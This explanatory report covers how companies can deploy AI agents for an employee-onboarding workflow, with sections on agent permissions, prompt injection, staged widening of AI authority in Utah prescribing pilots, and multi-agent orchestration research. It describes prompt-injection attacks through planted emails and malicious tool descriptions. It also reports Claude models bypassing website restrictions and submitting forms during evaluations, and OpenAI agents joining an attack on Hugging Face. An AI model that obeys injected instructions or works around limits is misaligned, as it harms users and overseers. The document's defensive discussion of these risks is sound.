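An agent needs credentials to act in any of these systems. If it uses the manager's login, it can do whatever the manager can, including approving its own laptop order, and the records won't show which of them did it. If it uses its own account with broad permissions, it may do things for the manager that the manager isn't allowed to do, such as looking up a colleague's salary. Security engineers call this the "confused deputy" problem. It is safer to give the agent its own identity, record whom it is working for, and allow an action only if both the agent and that person have permission to take it.

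The agent should also have only the rights it needs for the job, and only for as long as the job lasts, a rule called least privilege. For Priya, it needs to create one account but not delete any, and to add one person to the payroll but not read everyone else's pay. The NSA describes how users of a tool for the code-hosting site GitHub gave it blanket access to their projects, which allowed malicious or compromised tools to copy material from private projects into public ones.

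MCP lets a server show each user only the tools they have rights to use, but it doesn't require anyone to set those rights sensibly. In guidance published in May 2026, the NSA said that authorisation was optional and that many servers had no login check. The July version of MCP tightened the login rules, for example by tying credentials to the service that issued them.

Some actions are within the agent's permissions but should still need a person's approval. The MCP specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. But if the agent asks about every call, people will probably start clicking "yes" without reading. It is better to ask only before steps that are expensive or hard to reverse, and to show exactly what will happen, such as "Order this laptop for £1,400, delivered to the Leeds office" rather than "Allow purchase?" The harness or the receiving system has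 to block the step until the person answers, because instructing the model to wait is a much weaker safeguard.

### Instructions hidden in data

Permissions matter even more because someone other than the manager could steer the agent. A model receives the manager's instruction, the tool descriptions and the contents of every document as one sequence of text, and it has no fully reliable way to distinguish instructions from information. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read. For example, an email that looks like a delivery notice could contain a line telling the agent to forward the staff list.

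The attack can also come through the tools. The NSA describes a demonstration in which researchers connected an agent to a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious one. The malicious server's tool descriptions led the agent to hand over WhatsApp messages without the user noticing. The server showed a harmless description at installation and changed it later, so checking a tool only when it's installed isn't enough. When several agents work in a chain, one agent can pass the hidden instruction to the next in its output.

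Developers train models to ignore such instructions and add filters to catch them, but even a high success rate leaves a company vulnerable to repeated attempts. If an agent resists 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who can send it 200 messages has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. A company should therefore plan for an attacker misleading its agent. Denying the agent access to salaries prevents it from leaking them, and the company should require approval before an agent that reads email from strangers sends anything outside the company.

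Agents can also exceed their limits without an attacker's involvement. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* explains that in most cases a model couldn't finish its task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Some models submitted forms they should have left unsent. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

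Ren and colleagues suspected that their mathematics-trained models had this same habit of looking for a way past any obstacle. Anthropic seems to see a similar cause, since it is fixing or removing training environments that reward models for getting around restrictions, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. It also warned that training alone may not prevent unintended actions. Anthropic found these cases by looking for them, so they can't show how often such actions occur in ordinary office use.

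### Combining fixed flows, agents and people

A company doesn't have to choose between a workflow engine and an agent. It can have the engine control the order of the steps and call an agent only for those that vary. For Priya, the division might look like this:

| Step | Who does it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Create the user account | Script | The step is the same for everybody |
| Check her right to work | Agent gathers the documents, HR officer decides | A mistake could break the law |
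| Order the laptop | Agent chooses, manager approves | The choice depends on her job, and it costs money |
| Put her on the payroll | Agent fills in the form, script checks it | Unusual names and contracts need flexibility, but the totals must be right |

The engine won't start the payroll step until the HR officer has recorded a decision. An agent in charge of the whole job might forget this rule or justify an exception, but here the engine enforces it. However, somebody has to design the flow again, and it will stop at cases the designer didn't foresee. The company can send those cases to a person or to an agent with few permissions.

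Utah has a similar arrangement for renewing prescriptions. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a system from the company Doctronic that can renew 192 drugs for chronic conditions. A doctor sets the original treatment, and clinicians write the rules for renewal, such as requiring that the patient has had no bad reactions and missed no follow-ups. PYMNTS's *Utah Tests Allowing AI to OK Prescription Refills Without Physician Signoff* explains that the AI can approve a request that meets the rules, and that other cases go back to a person. The system logs every decision.

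### Widening authority in stages

In October 2026, Utah went further and let an AI issue new prescriptions. The state's Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* page explains that the office can adjust how a rule applies to one AI product for a limited, supervised period. In this case, it set aside the requirement for a licensed prescriber so that an app from the company Nolla Health could treat acne. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) gives the stages:

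| Patients | What a physician checks |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Every prescription, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Next 400 | Every prescription, within about a week afterwards |
| After that | At least 10% of prescriptions, once a month |

Even in the last stage, the app can choose from only eight creams and gels, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* adds that the pilot excludes severe acne and pregnant patients, and that the company must report harmful effects to the state within 24 hours. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that patients who don't improve go to a clinician.

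A pilot needs a standard for its results as well as a count of patients. Another Utah pilot, in which a company called Legion uses AI to renew prescriptions, sets one. Before the pilot can move to random checks, the Utah Department of Commerce requires that physicians agree with the AI in more than 98% of the first 250 cases and more than 99% of the next 1,000. That allows at most 4 disagreements in the first group and 9 in the second. Agreement is an imperfect test, because a physician who has approved fifty prescriptions in a row may check the next one less carefully.

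Small stages also miss rare harms. If the AI made a dangerous choice for one patient in 1,000, there would be only about a 10% chance of seeing one among the first 100 patients, and about 39% among the first 500. That chance of missing a harm may be acceptable for acne cream, but the results would be a weak basis for giving the AI the same authority over stronger drugs. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, doubts that an AI practising medicine on its own could meet the appropriate standards.

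Priya's employer could widen its agent's authority over payroll in the same way. HR would check every entry before it takes effect, then every entry afterwards, and finally only a sample. A university that hires hundreds of people a year could finish a first stage of 100 cases within months. A firm that hires ten a year would need ten years, and by then it would have replaced both the model and the payroll program several times. Such a firm would do better to begin with test cases in a copy of the program, or to keep a person checking every entry.

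## Dividing a job among several agents

Priya's employer could give all ten steps to one agent or divide them among several. Several agents can work at the same time, and each has its own context window, so the agent ordering the laptop doesn't need the payroll manual in its context. The company can also limit each agent to the permissions it needs. But the agents have to share information, and something has to assign the steps.

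### What an agent system consists of

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, define an agent system by four things:

S = (A, E, C, Ω)

A is the set of agents, and E is the environment they share. For Priya, E includes the HR system, the payroll program and the laptop supplier's shop. C is the communication pattern, meaning which agents can message which others. Ω is the orchestration rule, which determines which agent does each part of the job and what happens to the results.

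Each agent has a model, a set of possible tool calls, a memory and a decision function π, which picks the next action from the history so far. At step t, the agent acts, sees the result and adds both to its history:

αₜ = π(hₜ)

oₜ = E(αₜ)

hₜ₊₁ = f(hₜ, αₜ, oₜ)

Here h is the history, α is the action, o is the observation, and f is the rule for updating the history. If an agent is adding Priya to the payroll, its history might start with the manager's instruction and Priya's HR record. Its action is to submit the form, and the observation is the message "Surname missing". The agent's next action depends on the updated history, which includes this message.

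The agents share an environment, but each has its own history. If one agent creates Priya's account, the agent writing the welcome message won't have her login until it receives a message or looks it up. Kim and colleagues call the resulting overhead a "coordination tax". The agents have to compress their information into messages, which can lose details such as Priya's need for an accessible induction room.

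### Five designs

Kim and colleagues distinguish five standard designs by how the agents communicate:

| Design | Who communicates with whom | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single | There is only one agent | One agent does all ten steps |
| Independent | Nobody, and the system combines the separate results at the end | Five agents each get a laptop price from a different supplier, and a script picks the lowest |
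| Centralised | Each agent with an orchestrator | The orchestrator gives the account to one agent and payroll to another, and both report back |
| Decentralised | Agents with one another | The account agent sends Priya's login to the agent writing the welcome message |
| Hybrid | Agents with an orchestrator and with one another | The orchestrator assigns the steps, but the account agent sends the login directly |

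An agent that uses many tools or checks its own work is still a single agent, because one loop makes all the decisions. The independent design suits jobs whose parts don't affect one another. It would be a poor choice for Priya's whole first day, since the payroll agent would never receive the result of her right-to-work check.

The number of connections limits the decentralised design. If each of n agents can message every other, there are n(n − 1)/2 connections, or 45 for ten agents and 499,500 for a thousand. If one of the thousand acts as an orchestrator, they need only 999. But the orchestrator then has to read reports from 999 agents through one context window, so very large groups usually add layers of management or have agents save their results in a shared database.

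Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, offers both a centralised and a hybrid design. Osmani, in *Claude Code Swarms*, explains that its subagents report to a single parent and can't talk to each other. In its "agent teams", a lead creates teammates that can also message one another. They share a task list that tracks dependencies, and a teammate that finishes one task can claim another. An engineer at Anthropic has also tried running Claude without a lead, in an endless loop, with instructions to break the problem into pieces and work out what to do next. (Claude once ended its own loop by accident, with a command that shut down the program running it.)

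### The orchestrator's loop

Suppose the company chooses the centralised design, and the orchestrator receives the instruction "Get Priya ready to start on Monday".

The AI first lists the steps, perhaps from the company's checklist for new employees. The list must be complete, because if it omits the building pass, no subagent will be responsible for arranging one.

Next, it works out what each step has to wait for. This gives a dependency graph, a diagram with an arrow from each step to the steps that need its result. Priya's graph has five chains, leaving out arrows that only repeat what a longer chain already implies:

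1 → 2 → 6 → 10

1 → 3 → 4 → 10

1 → 3 → 8 → 9 → 10

1 → 5 → 9 → 10

1 → 7 → 10

The arrows must never form a circle. If the account needed the laptop's serial number and the laptop order needed the account's email address, neither step could start.

The orchestrator then assigns work. The UT Austin lecture *Parallel subagents* recommends launching only steps that are both ready and independent. A step is ready once everything before it in the graph has finished. Independence is harder to judge, and the lecture warns against assuming that two subtasks are safe to run together just because they have different names. The agents handling Priya's laptop order and building pass, for example, might both write to her HR record at the same moment. The orchestrator gives each subagent its task, the facts it needs and a description of what to send back.

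As subagents finish, the orchestrator collects their results. A short result such as "Order 5521, delivery Wednesday" is better than a full account of every click, which would fill the orchestrator's context window. The orchestrator also checks the results, for example by looking up the order in the supplier's system.

Finally, the orchestrator replans. Because the laptop is needed on Monday but won't arrive until Wednesday, it might add a step to borrow one from the IT department and make the welcome message wait for that instead. It then assigns the steps that have become ready and repeats the loop until no steps are left.

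Unlike a workflow engine, the orchestrator writes the graph for this case and can change it when something goes wrong. But UT Austin advises keeping the control flow in ordinary code, so a sensible harness would store the graph and enforce its order regardless of the model's output.

### How much time parallel work can save

The longest chain in the graph, or critical path, sets a limit on speed. If W is the total work, L is the length of the longest chain and p is the number of agents, then

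time ≥ the larger of L and W/p

Priya's job has ten steps, and its longest chain of dependent steps (1, 3, 8, 9, 10) has five. If every step takes equally long, parallel work can at most halve the time, even with a thousand agents.

| Agents | Rounds needed | One possible schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | One step after another |
| 2 | 6 | 1; 3 and 5; 2 and 8; 6 and 9; 4 and 7; 10 |
| 3 | 5 | 1; 2, 3 and 5; 4, 6 and 8; 7 and 9; 10 |
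| 4 or more | 5 | The same as for three |

The second agent saves four rounds, the third saves one, and the fourth saves none. UT Austin estimates that work with several agents can cost about 15 times as much as an ordinary chat.

Real steps differ in length, which can change the longest chain. Suppose each step takes two minutes, except that the manager needs two days to approve the laptop. The longest chain is now steps 1, 5, 9 and 10, and nearly all of that time is spent waiting for the approval. A single agent that did the other steps during the wait would finish as soon as a group would, so the company would save more time by reminding the manager than by adding agents.

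The limit is much higher when there are many similar jobs. A university that hires 200 people has 200 copies of this graph, which hardly depend on one another. That makes 2,000 steps, but the longest chain still has five, so parallel work could in principle be 400 times as fast. In practice, the HR officer who decides on right-to-work checks would become the bottleneck long before the speedup reached 400.

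### Learning to divide the work

Developers can tell an orchestrator how to divide a job, or they can train it to decide for itself. Kimi Team trained Kimi K2.5 to decide for itself, using parallel-agent reinforcement learning. The orchestrator gets tools for creating subagents and assigning them tasks, and reinforcement learning adjusts it based on the results. According to Kimi Team's announcement, it can direct up to 100 subagents, with a combined total of up to 1,500 tool calls.

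Kimi Team trained only the orchestrator. The subagents run on earlier versions of the same model, and their weights stay fixed. Training every agent on the final result would be unstable. It would also reward some bad work and penalize some good work, because a subagent can make mistakes when the group succeeds or do its part correctly when the group fails. With fixed subagents, the orchestrator can treat their reports like results from any other tool and learn how best to use them. The team began with small subagents to save computation and switched to larger ones later.

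The reward has three parts:

r = λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_perf

The last part of the reward, r_perf, measures how well the group did the whole task. Rewarding only this can lead to what Kimi Team calls "serial collapse", in which the orchestrator does everything itself. An orchestrator that hasn't yet learned to delegate may well do better alone, but it has to delegate to learn how. The first part, r_parallel, therefore rewards it for creating subagents.

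The orchestrator could easily exploit that reward by creating dozens of subagents with pointless tasks, which Kimi Team calls "spurious parallelism". The middle part, r_finish, counters this by rewarding subtasks that subagents complete. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training, so by the end the reward depends only on the quality of the result.

Kimi Team also limited how long the orchestrator could take, using a measure based on the critical path:

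critical steps = Σₜ (S_main(t) + maxᵢ S_sub,i(t))

The job runs in stages, numbered t. In each stage, the orchestrator takes S_main steps, usually one, and subagent i takes S_sub,i steps. The stage's length is S_main plus the largest S_sub,i. If three subagents take 4, 6 and 20 steps, the length is 1 + 20 = 21 steps. Adding a fourth subagent shortens the stage only if it takes over some of the 20 steps. If it takes half of them, the length falls to 1 + 10 = 11.

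Suppose each of the ten steps on Priya's list takes a subagent six actions. One agent would need 60 actions, while a group working in five stages, with one orchestrator action per stage, would need 5 × (1 + 6) = 35 critical steps. The orchestrator's actions reduce the maximum gain from 2 times to about 1.7 times.

Kimi Team trained the orchestrator on tasks that take too long to do one step at a time, such as searching many sources or downloading large numbers of files. Its prompts contained no instruction to work in parallel. It learned to do so more often as training went on, and its accuracy rose. But dividing the work is an advantage on these tasks, so the results are weaker evidence that the orchestrator would recognise a job it should do alone.

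The main results come from BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web:

| Set-up | Score |
|---|---|
| One agent | 60.6% |
| One agent that clears old material from its context window | 74.9% |
| Orchestrator with subagents | 78.4% |

The group beat the plain agent by 17.8 points, but a single agent that managed its context beat it by 14.3. Much of the group's advantage may therefore come from giving each agent a fresh context window, and a company can get some of that benefit more cheaply with a single agent. The remaining 3.5 points may not all come from teamwork. The orchestrator could take 15 steps and each subagent 100, so ten subagents could take 1,000 steps between them. Separating the effect of teamwork from that of extra computation would require giving the single agent as much computation as the group.

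On WideSearch, which involves collecting many facts from many sources, the group scored 79.0% and a single agent scored 72.7%. This comparison favors the group because the single agent had no context management, and Kimi Team counted any task that overflowed its context window as a failure. The gain in speed is clearer. To reach a given score on wide searches, the group needed about a third as many critical steps at lower target scores and less than a quarter as many at higher ones.

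The subagents here run on the same model with different instructions, though the orchestrator may call one a physics researcher and another a fact checker. This makes them different from the specialists Drexler imagined.

### Trees of planners and workers

Some companies have used far larger groups, mostly to write software. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had a large group of agents build a web browser in early 2026. Fortune (2026) described the project as buggy, incomplete and expensive. In July, Cursor published Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, which describes a redesigned system.

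The new system organises a job as a tree. A planner splits the goal into parts, further planners split those parts again, and workers carry out the smallest pieces. Only the workers write code, and they do no planning. Lin argues that a single agent on a long job has to remember the overall goal, its place in the tree and the details of the current piece at once, and does one of these badly. In the tree, each agent needs only its own part. Like the BrowseComp scores, this suggests that context matters at least as much as working in parallel, although Lin offers the explanation as a suspicion, not a measured result.

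Cursor's agents ran into problems that are rare in human teams, partly because they make up to about 1,000 changes a second:

| Problem | Cursor's remedy |
|---|---|
| Two planners build the same thing in different ways without knowing it | Planners settle design questions before delegating, so that no two branches decide the same one |
| Two planners keep undoing each other's changes | Agents record decisions in shared documents, and another agent reconciles contradictions |
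| Two workers change the same file | A neutral agent combines the changes |
| One file grows until everybody is working in it | The system blocks changes while an agent splits the file up |
| Agents leave the core code alone even when it needs changing | An agent may change it and explain why in a comment, which other agents find when their own code stops working |

The first problem could easily affect Priya. The payroll agent and the account agent might each invent a surname for her, leaving the two systems with conflicting records. The orchestrator should decide once how to record her name and send that decision to both agents.

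To test the redesign, Cursor had its old and new systems build a copy of SQLite, a widely used database program, in the programming language Rust. The agents had the 835-page manual but no internet access, original code or tests. Office work rarely comes with such a detailed specification. Cursor then graded the results on millions of database queries with known answers. After four hours, the new system passed between 73% and 85% of them, depending on the models, and every version later reached 100%. The old system's scores ranged from 11% to 77%.

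The runs with the model Grok 4.5 show why organisation mattered. Under the old system, the agents made 68,000 changes in two hours, about 70 times as many as under the new one. Most of this work was probably wasted. By the time Cursor paused the run, it had accumulated more than 70,000 conflicts between changes, compared with fewer than 1,000 in four hours under the new system. Under the old system, 1,173 agents had worked on a single file, and the code included three separate packages for handling SQL, the database's query language.

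Costs varied more than quality. With GPT-5.5 as both planner and worker, the job cost $10,565, including $9,373 for the workers. When Anthropic's Opus 4.8 planned and the cheaper Composer 2.5 did the work, it cost $1,339, including $411 for the workers. Lin concludes that a job needs the strongest model at only a few points, mainly when dividing up the work and making design decisions.

Choosing a planner on price alone would be a mistake, because a planner that costs less can make the whole job cost more. Anthropic charges about twice as much per token (a word or part of a word) for Fable 5 as for Opus 4.8, but Fable 5 used so few tokens to plan that the planning cost slightly less. The workers under it then used several times as many tokens as those under Opus 4.8, and the whole job cost substantially more.

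The experiment compares two ways of organising a group of agents. Cursor also ran Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 alone but graded those runs only informally, so we can't tell from the results whether a group was better than one agent. SQLite's code is public, so the models had very probably seen it during pre-training, and a company that wants a program nobody has written before shouldn't expect the same scores.

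### A thousand agents on one proof

Anthropic's largest published experiments use about a thousand agents. In one, the agents had to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, which means writing its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in 1995, states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2.

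Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes a first success in September. Dozens of agents worked for 11 days and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. Early attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that Columbia University's DAPLab (2026) helped build. Prove2Me keeps all the statements in one tree and tracks which depend on which. An agent can therefore look up which statements are ready to prove, just as the orchestrator does with Priya's steps.

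In November, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) reported a second run without Prove2Me. One lead and 999 helpers finished in 28.7 hours, using a third as many output tokens and producing a proof a seventh as long. Each agent had its own virtual machine, because earlier groups of 100 on a shared machine had often run out of memory or processing power. The agents shared their code through Git, a standard tool for combining changes, and everything else through a database. Anthropic told the lead to divide the work but did not specify how.

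*Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes the run in more detail. In the first ten minutes, the lead set up five database tables for assignments, plans, notes, subtasks and finished work. It had 60 statements to prove and gave each to a group of 16 or 17 helpers. After about 27 minutes, the team had proved three. The lead then set aside 47 that the helpers thought too hard for the time available and moved nearly everyone to the other ten. Those ten took about 70 minutes. Later, helpers began creating and claiming subtasks without waiting for the lead, so the centralised group became more of a hybrid.

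The Langlands–Tunnell theorem delayed the rest of the proof. An agent had earlier estimated the chance of proving it at below 1%. The lead eventually assigned about 750 helpers to it, and they split it into 2,418 subtasks, up to ten levels deep. They proved it after 28.4 hours, and Lean confirmed the whole proof 18 minutes later. Splitting a hard step into parts that can run in parallel shortens the critical path, which adding helpers to an undivided step can't do.

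The improvement over September can't be credited to the larger group alone, because the model was newer and the agents started with definitions, a sketch of the route and 47 lemmas (small supporting results) already proved in the first run. The harness also sent the lead agent 19 reminders to keep going. We can't tell from one successful run how often a team like this would succeed.

*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) gives a price of $40 per million output tokens. At that price, the cost would have been around $80,000, assuming about 2 billion output tokens, a third of the 6 billion used in September. This estimate excludes the cost of everything the agents read.

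Fable 5.2 also coordinated more than 1,000 subagents to build an operating system from an empty folder. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports that the subagents wrote, tested and reviewed code around the clock for eight days. The system starts up on a laptop and has drivers for the disk, keyboard and network, as well as file storage, windows, a login screen and an installer. This is an impressive amount of working software, but a list of features doesn't show how often the system crashes, how secure it is or how hard it would be to maintain. No program can confirm that an operating system is good in the way that Lean can confirm a whole proof.

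### Training agents to work together

Kimi Team trained one orchestrator to use subagents that don't learn. OpenAI sometimes trains its models in environments with other agents. The newsletter Understanding AI reports, from interviews with the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, that OpenAI gives the models tools to message each other and encourages them to pursue goals together. Brown said this training was very difficult. Earlier reasoning models had learned to reason on their own, and messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning.

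The trained agents can organise themselves, for both harmful and useful work. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. They formed teams and divided up the work without anyone telling them to. In September, OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had taken a few days to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow.

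Nobody knows whether the job needed 10,000 agents. Brown said that 1,000 might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI hadn't tested this because running thousands of agents is expensive. Anthropic compared group sizes for Opus 5.5, the model it recommends for everyday tasks. Most of the gain came from going from one agent to ten. A group of 100 was far ahead after two hours, but groups of 10 and 30 caught up when given more time.

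Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, describes such diminishing returns with λ, a number economists use for human teams (unrelated to the weights in Kimi's reward). In the usual formula, N workers are N^λ times as fast as one, so if λ is 1, doubling the workers doubles the speed. Ord estimates that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for groups of agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. At those values, 1,000 agents would be about 32 to 126 times as fast as one, but would do about 8 to 32 times as much total work to finish the same job. The extra work could be worthwhile for an urgent proof, but hardly for setting up an email account.

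Brown gave the group less than 10% of the credit for the Navier–Stokes result and most of it to the strength of the model.

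## When several agents do better than one

A group of agents usually does more computation than one agent, so a higher score doesn't show that working together helped. An equal-compute comparison controls for this by giving one agent and a group the same amount of computation. Researchers measure computation in tokens, model calls, running time or dollars, and a comparison that is equal by one measure can be quite unequal by another.

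### Six kinds of work

Kim and colleagues ran the most systematic comparison so far. The later version of their study covers 260 configurations, each combining a model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic with one of six benchmarks and one of the five designs (single, independent, centralised, decentralised and hybrid). Groups normally had three agents, plus an orchestrator if the design called for one. All configurations had the same tools, the same prompts and the same average reasoning budget of 4,800 tokens per attempt, which the agents in a group had to share.

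The table shows the single agent's average score and the relative change with the best and worst group designs. On the finance benchmark, for example, a rise of 80.8% means the score went from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Benchmark | Work | One agent | Best group | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Analysing companies' finances | 34.9% | Centralised, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information across websites | 31.8% | Decentralised, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
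| Workbench | Office tasks such as email and calendars | 62.9% | Decentralised, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | Independent, +1.7% | Centralised, −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
| PlanCraft | Making items in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

Over all six benchmarks and all four group designs, the average change was −0.3%.

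The finance questions are easy to divide because one agent can read the news while another goes through company filings. In PlanCraft, every action changes the items available for the next one, so the agents used much of their budget keeping one another informed and had less left for planning. Of the tasks for Priya's first day, getting laptop prices from five suppliers divides well, but creating her account, booking her induction and writing her welcome message do not. On Workbench, the closest of the six benchmarks to her workflow, the best group did only slightly better than one agent.

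The budget was only 4,800 tokens, though, or about 3,600 words, and centralised groups spread it over an average of 28 turns, compared with 7 for a single agent. Kim and colleagues conclude that, on a fixed budget, agents have too few tokens left for reasoning once a group exceeds three or four. A larger budget might well raise that limit. The budgets also weren't equal in every respect. Centralised groups and the single agent had almost the same success rate, but the single agent had about three times as many successes per token, so the groups must have used more tokens in total.

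### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues also fitted an equation that predicts a system's score from the model's capability, the number of tools, the number of agents, the single agent's score and several measures of coordination. Two of its coefficients determine whether more agents help:

effect of more agents = 0.040 − 0.236 × P

Here P is the single agent's score, in standard deviations above the average. The effect is zero when P is 0.040/0.236, or about 0.17, which is a score of roughly 45%. Above that, the equation predicts that adding agents makes performance worse. This is plausible, because a strong agent leaves little room for improvement, while coordination still adds overhead.

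In a test on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, the rule correctly predicted in 15 of 16 cases whether the best of the four group designs would beat the single agent. But each case had only 20 tasks, so a score could easily be off by 20 percentage points. Luck also produces some of this pattern. If the single agent scores below its true ability by chance, the group's gain looks large, and if it scores above, the group seems to make things worse.

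The threshold is also very uncertain. The data are compatible with any value between −0.074 and 0.155 for the first coefficient, so the threshold could be anywhere from about 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it. The second coefficient is no longer statistically significant once the analysis allows for similarities between results from the same benchmark. The single agent's score still predicts the system's score well, which Kim and colleagues count as support for the threshold, but this may only mean that work that is hard for one agent is also hard for a group.

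The equation fits less well than it first seemed to. In January 2026, Kim and colleagues reported a first version of the study, with 180 configurations and four benchmarks, where the equation explained 51% of the variation in scores it hadn't been fitted to. With 260 configurations, this fell to 37%, or 41% with a better measure of the models' capability. An equation that used only capability, tools and the number of agents explained 36%, so the coordination measures added almost nothing. The full equation correctly predicted the best design for 87% of the configurations held back for testing. But when Kim and colleagues tried it on three newer models, it always predicted that the hybrid design would be best, which was wrong every time.

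In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) tested the 45% rule on customer service, with a simulated customer who supplied information bit by bit. Their group had one agent that coordinated the others and talked to the customer, one that used the database and one that advised on company policy. They based the group's token limit on how many tokens the single agent had used. Over about 7,950 conversations, no group beat the single agent under the main simulated customer, and groups scored 28 percentage points lower on average. In the two cases where the rule predicted a gain, the group scored 13 and 22 points lower. Without a token limit, the group at best matched the single agent, using 5.5 times as many tokens.

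However, this group had a serious flaw. Its orchestrator never received the descriptions of the database tools, and when the database agent was ordered to change records, it carried out the order exactly as written only about a quarter of the time. A better-designed group would probably lose by less. Still, the flaw is typical of what can go wrong when one agent plans and another acts.

### The cost of many tools

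Kim and colleagues conclude that groups of agents lose more performance on tasks with many tools, because splitting the budget leaves each agent with too little to handle them. The six benchmarks don't show a clear pattern. Workbench has 16 tools, and the groups' results there ranged from −11% to +5.6%. Terminal-Bench has two, and the range was −19.2% to +1.7%.

The statistical evidence is a negative coefficient for efficiency multiplied by the number of tools, where efficiency is the success rate divided by the relative number of turns. The coefficient shrank from −0.330 in the first version to −0.096 in the later one, and it too loses significance after the correction for shared benchmarks. Its sign is also puzzling, because single agents are the most efficient, so on tasks with many tools a negative coefficient lowers the prediction for single agents rather than groups. Priya's employer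 shouldn't choose between one agent and several on this basis.

### What error amplification measures

According to Kim and colleagues, independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised groups 4.4 times. The single agents failed 53.4% of the time, so even a group that always failed would have failed only 1.9 times as often. The 17.2 figure therefore cannot mean that independent agents fail 17.2 times as often as one agent.

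The first version of the study defined error amplification as a ratio of failure rates. According to the later version, 17.2 and 4.4 are trace-level figures. They compare errors in the agents' execution traces, which are running records of their work, with those of a single agent. A separate task-level measure compares how often the whole task fails. The last column below roughly estimates that measure from the average success rates.

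| Design | Trace-level error amplification | Tasks failed | Failures relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 1.0 | 53.4% | 1.00 |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 53.7% | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 54.8% | 1.03 |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 52.3% | 0.98 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 63.0% | 1.18 |

Decentralised groups had nearly eight times the trace-level errors of one agent but failed slightly less often, so most of these errors evidently don't decide the outcome. For example, three agents might each invent a surname for Priya in their notes, but her payroll form would still be right if somebody checked it against the HR record. In the equation, error amplification had no detectable effect when the single agent's score was average, but its effect became more negative as that score rose. This remained significant after the correction for shared benchmarks.

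An orchestrator seems to catch some mistakes. Agents overlooked facts established earlier at a rate of 8.3% in centralised groups, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents. Hybrid groups created a new problem. Misread messages and conflicting assignments occurred at a rate of 12.4%, compared with 1.8% in centralised groups.

### What messages can add

Information theory gives a reason to expect little from a group whose agents all know the same things. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, call the correct answer Y, everything a single agent can see C, and the messages that agents in a group write from it M. The data processing inequality then states that

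I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C)

I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Messages written from C can leave out information about the answer but can't add any. For instance, a summary of Priya's HR record can't contain more information about her start date than the record does. So a single agent with C could in principle do at least as well as the group, because it could write the same messages itself and reach the same conclusion.

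This assumes that the agent makes full use of C. Real models overlook facts in long or messy documents, so the agent works with a degraded version of C. The inequality doesn't imply that M contains less information than this degraded version. Several agents reading ten pages each might pass on a fact that one agent reading a hundred pages would miss.

The situation also changes when agents have different evidence. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, separates what every agent sees, X_shared, from what only one agent sees, X₁ to X_K. Messages can't add information if

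I(Y; X₁, …, X_K | X_shared) = 0

that is, if the private evidence reveals nothing about the answer beyond what everyone already knows. Otherwise they can. Sometimes the evidence is useful only when combined. Suppose three agents each hold one form, each form is equally likely to be signed or unsigned, and the question is whether an odd number are signed. Any two agents together know nothing about the answer, but all three know it for certain.

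A model with all the facts may still need more reasoning to work out the answer, and reading another agent's attempt might be a good way to get that reasoning. The theorem therefore can't show whether a group is a better use of computation than a single agent that thinks for longer.

### Who knows what about Priya

In Priya's workflow, the systems and people involved do know different things:

| System or person | What only it knows at first | How the main agent can find out |
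|---|---|---|
| HR system | Her legal name, start date and access needs | Tool call |
| Account system | Her new login | Tool call |
| Pass system | Which doors her pass opens | Tool call |
| Payroll program | Her salary and tax code | Tool call, if it has permission |
| Laptop supplier's agent | Stock and delivery dates | By asking |
| HR officer | Whether her documents are acceptable | By asking |

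Most of this evidence is spread across programs, and one agent can read them all. Giving each program its own agent wouldn't add any facts, and some could get lost in the messages between agents. Another agent adds information when it can see something the main agent can't, such as the supplier's stock or, if the company keeps salaries confidential, the payroll program.

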